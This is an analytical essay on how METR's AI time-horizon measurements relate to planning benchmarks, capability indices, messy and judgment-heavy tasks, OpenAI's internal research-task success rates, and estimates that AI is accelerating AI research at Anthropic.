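Lee gives the horizon for GPT-3.5. METR measured the first two models on its original tasks and the other three on the larger set. The planning scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro come from the later version of the study and differ slightly from the 155 and 146 in the earlier one.

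The five models rank in the same order in every column. If the two measures were unrelated, there would be only a 1 in 120 chance that the models would rank in the same order on both. But this is also the order in which the models were released, and both measures rose over time, so release dates would have predicted the ranking just as well.

The two measures agree less on the size of the improvements than on the order of the models. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon 3.5 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's but solved only 27% more planning problems. Gemini 3 Pro solved 28 more planning problems than GPT-5, but its horizon was hardly any longer. METR's confidence intervals are wide enough to hide a real difference between those two horizons, and five models are too few to tell whether the mismatch is meaningful.

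A better comparison would use models released at about the same time. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both came out in February 2026, and Opus 4.6 had almost twice the time horizon. The planning study includes no Claude models, even though several have held METR's record. If Opus 4.6 also solved more of the planning problems, that would be some evidence that planning scores and time horizons are connected by more than the general progress of AI. If it solved far fewer, formal planning would seem to be a poor predictor of which of two current models is the better agent. Settling the question would take many such pairs.

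### Is there a common ability behind both?

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even in different subjects. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses this pattern to combine results from many benchmarks into one score. The calculation resembles the item response model used to study planning tests, but adds a number for each benchmark that sets how quickly scores rise with ability.

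The index tracks time horizons fairly closely. Naam reports that among the models METR has measured, a gain of about five points goes with a doubling of the 80% horizon, so a model that scores 15 points higher than another should have an 80% horizon about eight times as long. Since the index covers much besides long software tasks, the correlation suggests that horizons partly reflect a general ability.

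Naam also reports a forecast by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Todd used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The agreement with METR's reported work week is encouraging, but a single estimate of a rough quantity could be right by luck.

The index assumes a single underlying ability, so it can't show that only one exists. Epoch tested this assumption in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), which looked for groups of benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together. The largest factor resembled general capability. The second largest distinguished models that were good at acting as agents but weaker at maths and at understanding images, as Anthropic's Claude models typically are. Two models with similar general ability can therefore differ a good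 deal in how well they work as agents.

The common factor is also hard to interpret because developers improved most abilities at the same time, so almost any two tests will look related if the data include both old and new models. Evidence from models of similar age is more useful, and Epoch's second factor suggests that performance on puzzles and performance on long tasks are less closely related among such models.

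A common factor would also mean that planning benchmarks were better predictors than the sceptics' record suggests. Someone who plotted the competition scores by release date, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, would have expected agents to improve, much as METR did. The forecasts failed where people took a low score at one point in time as evidence of what later models could never do.

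## How far do measured horizons carry over to open-ended work?

A time horizon measured on software tasks with automatic scoring carries over only partly to open-ended work. In METR's November 2026 results, the best agents reportedly had a time horizon of about a work week. A month earlier, agents inside OpenAI finished fewer than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. The two results are based on different measures of time and different standards of success, so the true gap is probably smaller than it looks, though unlikely to be zero. Agents that can't finish such work alone may still speed it up a good deal when people direct them.

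### What open-ended work adds

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a new language model is worse at arithmetic than the previous one. The agent has to decide what would count as an explanation. Testing an idea may mean training a model for several days, so the agent has time to test only a few, and a wasted run uses computing power that colleagues wanted. Another team may have changed the training data without writing it down, and the agent would then learn of the change only by asking. Two experts may disagree about whether the agent's final answer is right.

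Ordinary jobs have many of these features. As Lee points out, tasks in real workplaces often connect to other tasks and involve other people. Sometimes it isn't clear what needs doing, and the goal may change during the work.

These features make it harder for an agent to repair its mistakes. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine in ten of its errors has an even chance of completing a 693-step task. If feedback is so slow or vague that an agent with the same 99% accuracy per step repairs only one error in ten, it has an even chance of completing a 77-step task.

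It is harder for developers to train agents on work where success is hard to define or slow to confirm, because reinforcement learning needs a way to score the work. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of such work. Agents may therefore be weaker at it partly because they have had less training on it.

### METR's test of messy tasks

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues made an early attempt to measure the effect of messiness by rating their tasks on 16 features. These include whether a mistake is irreversible, whether every attempt uses up a limited resource, whether success is hard to measure, and whether an agent can tell which changes its own actions caused.

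Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on them. Both findings would hold if messiness made a task as hard for an agent as a tidy task four times as long. The horizon for messy tasks would then always be a quarter of the horizon for tidy ones, or two doublings behind. If horizons double every seven months, agents would reach each level on messy tasks 14 months later than on tidy ones.

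People who expect fast automation tend to rely on the rate of improvement, while sceptics tend to rely on the level of performance. The 30% ceiling on the messier half of tasks, which Witkin emphasises, needs careful interpretation because it averages over tasks of very different lengths. The best models at the time had horizons of an hour or two, so they would have failed many of the longer tasks even if those tasks had been tidy.

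Low reliability was another reason agents were less useful at work than their benchmark scores suggested. When METR announced the results, Kwa and colleagues wrote that the best models could do some tasks that take experts hours, but could reliably complete only tasks of up to a few minutes. A person who has to redo half of the two-hour jobs they give an agent may well stop delegating them, even if the jobs are tidy.

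The main weakness of the messiness analysis is that even the messier tasks were fairly tidy compared with real research. Agents could be hardly improving on tasks above some level of messiness, and we could not tell from these tasks.

### Tasks that call for judgment

METR's update of 20 November 2026 added tasks of this harder kind. The post by Kinniment and colleagues covers public models and abilities relevant to AI research, and two of its tasks test judgment.

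In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. This is realistic research work. The designer has to choose an ability worth measuring, think of tasks that measure it, and foresee how a model might pass without having it. No program can check whether a design is good.

According to a summary by Newsroom America, METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The summary also reports that METR considers newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" and models from a year ago "clearly below the bar". These statements could both be true if the bar is a minimum standard, since an evaluation could meet it without being useful.

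On that reading, agents have improved at designing evaluations, but METR still wouldn't use their designs. How bad a result that is depends on how often people's designs are useful, since research organisations also reject many of their own staff's ideas.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. This is less like a researcher's daily work, but it tests whether models can tell a good argument from a bad one without running an experiment, an ability research depends on. An agent that lacks it may pursue a bad idea for days, with no error message to stop it.

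Neither result gives a growth rate, because the gap between "clearly below" and "borderline above" can't be counted in doublings the way growth in a horizon measured in minutes can. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks that are hard to verify to remain difficult to establish. A qualified person has to read each answer, and readers can disagree, so such tests are likely to stay small and noisy. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied the limits of AI evaluations, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the move to more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

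### Work that passes a test but not a reader

The standard of success matters even for ordinary programming. A study linked in METR's progress report examined code that agents wrote for SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects. Some of the code passed the benchmark's tests, but the projects' maintainers would not have accepted it. A test checks what the code does in the cases the test's author thought of, while a maintainer also has to read the code, fit it into the rest of the project and change it later.

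A stricter standard for success can shorten a horizon considerably. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours. If reviewers accepted three-quarters of the work that passes the tests, whatever the task's length, the agent would have to pass two-thirds of the time to get half of its work accepted. On its success curve, it passes that often only on tasks of up to about 3.7 hours. It would have no 80% horizon, because reviewers would reject a quarter of its passing work on even the shortest tasks.

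An agent may still be able to do acceptable work even if a maintainer rejects its code. Human programmers whose code is rejected usually get comments and a chance to improve it. An agent that could respond to the same comments might fix much of its rejected work, though someone would have to spend time writing them.

Research can fail in the same way. An agent might write working code and run every experiment correctly, but the researcher who asked for the work might reject it because the experiments don't answer the question. A time horizon based on automatic scoring mostly reflects the engineering, so it reveals little about such failures.

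### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how agents do at work that employees actually give them. In November 2026 OpenAI estimated how often agents completed research tasks on their own, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

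The rate for the longer tasks more than doubled in seven months. Both October rates are still far below what one would expect from METR's results. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a success curve as flat as Opus 4.6's should complete about 83% of the tasks in the first row and 76% of those in the second.

METR's formula also turns OpenAI's percentages into rough horizons. Assume that each row's tasks sit at the middle of its range on a doubling scale, at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. In October, the log-odds of success fell by 0.46 from the first row to the second, which is one doubling of human time. The corresponding slope for Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks is 0.41. So length seems to matter about as much inside OpenAI as it does in METR's tests, but agents start from a lower level. The implied horizons are:

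| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | about 2.2 hours | about 16 minutes |

These estimates are very rough because each month has only two points, and the 80% values require extending the curve far below the shortest tasks in the table. Even so, the growth in these estimates depends heavily on the chosen success rate. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, or one doubling every five months, only somewhat slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly grew.

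The averages also combine very different success rates for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users.

Monitoring a run mostly means watching for known signs of trouble. Code for serving models has to run fast and fit into a large existing system, so a poor early choice can cause serious problems later, which may be one reason for the low score. The tasks may also differ in length, so the percentages alone can't show that the kind of work causes the difference in scores.

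The mix of tasks affects the overall rate too. If the three kinds made up equal shares of the work, agents would succeed on 46% of it. If half of the work was monitoring and the rest split evenly, the rate would be 55%, and if only a tenth was monitoring, it would be 35%. A company could therefore report a 20-point rise or fall without any change in its agents. Researchers also tend to hand over harder work as agents improve, so the overall rate would understate their progress.

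### Naam's comparison with METR's trend

Naam draws a much stronger conclusion from these figures in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He estimates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes. His estimate is higher than OpenAI's own figure because he allows for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. For Google, he gets about nine minutes from a similar chart, covering one period, that the company published when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model.

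He compares these with 80% horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, where five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. The estimated horizon works out to about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as its internal one, and about six hours for Google, 41 times as long as its internal one.

METR didn't measure those nine and six hours, so some of the gap could come from the rule of five points per doubling, though probably not much. Naam gives the measured 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an older model, as four hours, which is still 15 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 27 times as long as the Google figure.

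A more serious problem is that the two sides may measure human time differently. METR times skilled people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the company's code, its clock runs much faster. In METR's small experiment with its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Naam knows about this difference and puts it at up to tenfold. The table shows how much of his gap would remain after correcting for it:

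| Newcomers take | Gap left at OpenAI | Gap left at Google |
|---|---|---|
| as long as insiders | 33 times | 41 times |
| 5 times as long | 6.6 times | 8.2 times |
| 10 times as long | 3.3 times | 4.1 times |
| 18 times as long | 1.8 times | 2.3 times |

Familiarity could therefore explain most of the gap, though the effect would have to be near the top of METR's range to explain nearly all of it. This correction doesn't make the internal figures misleading, because a company that wants to know how much work it can hand over needs to compare the agent with its own employees, who know the code. METR's horizon is a better measure of how the agent compares with a capable person who is new to the code.

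Faulty tasks explain less of the gap. If 20% of the tasks OpenAI's researchers assigned had been impossible as written, agents would have succeeded on 57.5% of the remaining tasks, and on about 44% in October. The same rough calculation would then give an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes instead of 16, which is still far short of nine hours.

The definition of success could matter more. METR's programs check a finished product, while the OpenAI figures concern research that an employee wanted done. If a fifth of the work that passes METR's tests would disappoint the person who asked for it, the 80% horizon on METR's tasks would fall to almost zero. OpenAI's rates also count only what agents complete on their own. An agent that does nearly all of a job but needs one sentence of advice to finish presumably counts as a failure, even though it has saved the researcher several hours.

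It also matters whether the gap is growing. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at one doubling every 3.6 months, the rate in press reports of METR's update. If both horizons grew at that rate, agents would do at OpenAI in mid-2028 what they were estimated to be able to do in late 2026. Naam argues that the rates differ, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply.

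The rough horizons calculated from OpenAI's table are consistent with his view at 80% success but much less so at 50%. METR, by contrast, finds that its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. Some real requests may fail for reasons that better models can't fix, such as a missing permission or a badly worded instruction, and such failures hold down the 80% horizon much more than the 50% one. Alternatively, agents may be learning to do harder work without becoming more dependable at easy work. The published rates fit either explanation, and four months is a short period for estimating a trend.

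Naam's evidence is a good reason not to take METR's chart to mean that an agent with a 40-hour horizon could take over half of a researcher's week-long projects. It is weaker support for his claim that the gap keeps growing.

### How research can speed up when agents can't do it alone

An agent with a short horizon for unaided work can still speed up research substantially. Suppose a project consists of ten pieces that each take a researcher four hours, and an agent succeeds at half of them. If the pieces are independent, the agent's chance of finishing the project alone is about one in a thousand. But the researcher can give it every piece, spend 20 minutes on each to explain the job and check the result, and redo the five failures. The project then takes about 23 hours instead of 40.

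The gain depends on how quickly the researcher can check the work. If explaining and checking took two hours per piece, the project would take 40 hours again and the agent would save no time. This is another reason judgment matters, since work that no program can score usually also takes people longer to check.

OpenAI's researchers behave as if agents are valuable. At the prices customers pay, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. The researchers were also asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and their median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means a team of six with agents would get as much done as a team of ten without them, a speed-up of about 1.7 times per person. But the question was hypothetical, and such questions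 are hard to answer accurately.

The strongest claim about such help comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. thezvi quotes the main findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI).

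METR based this partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the comparison includes three internal models that are better than any the public has seen. They affect the result somewhat, since Anthropic's earlier estimate without the newest models was 1.7.

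Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and much less by working on its own. When METR (2026) reviewed a risk report from Anthropic in May, it had already objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. A company that waits until agents can do whole research projects alone may therefore notice AI's effect on research too late.

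METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. It is confident that the cause isn't faster growth in the computing power used for training. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up, but METR thinks they can't explain why it has lasted.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of progress. She works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the unredacted report. Her argument runs as follows:

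1. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If each used to contribute half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. She uses a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and also computing power for experiments. In her simple model, both matter equally, and the pace of discovery is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute).
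3. With the same experiment compute, a pace two to three times as fast requires the square of that in labour, or four to nine times as much.
4. Each discovery makes the next one harder to find, so keeping up the faster pace requires still more. Her best guess is about ten times.

A tenfold speed-up is hard to reconcile with the ten-piece project. If an agent fails at half of the pieces and the researcher redoes them, the researcher still spends 20 of the original 40 hours, so the speed-up is at most twofold, even if checking takes no time. For a tenfold speed-up, the researcher could spend at most four hours on the whole project.

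There are several possible explanations. Anthropic's agents may do better than OpenAI's, or failed attempts may still save most of the work. Agents may also run many experiments that nobody would have had time for, which a comparison of hours on a fixed project would not count. Cotra's model may be wrong, for example because experiment compute has grown too. AI may also have contributed less to the speed-up than METR thinks.

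Cotra notes that ten times is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report. This adds little support, because METR considers those reports very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that they came from informal Slack polls, which staff answered with little effort, and that one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR had similarly criticized an earlier Anthropic survey, in part because it had few participants and Anthropic counted one missing answer as a no.

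The doubling in the rate of improvement is uncertain. METR says the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. Anthropic's models could start improving twice as fast at tasks with an answer key without doing so at open-ended work such as designing evaluations. METR also says that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to the normal pace would look like a speed-up.

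Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public improvement came from catching up with its competitors. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which excluded only faster growth in training compute. Spending can also buy staff, data and compute for experiments.

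Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR reports that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to read it. METR's estimate therefore deserves weight because it comes from people who saw the data, but less weight than a result that others could check.

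Anthropic hasn't published success rates by task length in as much detail as OpenAI has. Those rates would show whether Anthropic's agents complete much more research work alone than OpenAI's, or whether its researchers get more out of agents that fail about as often as OpenAI's.
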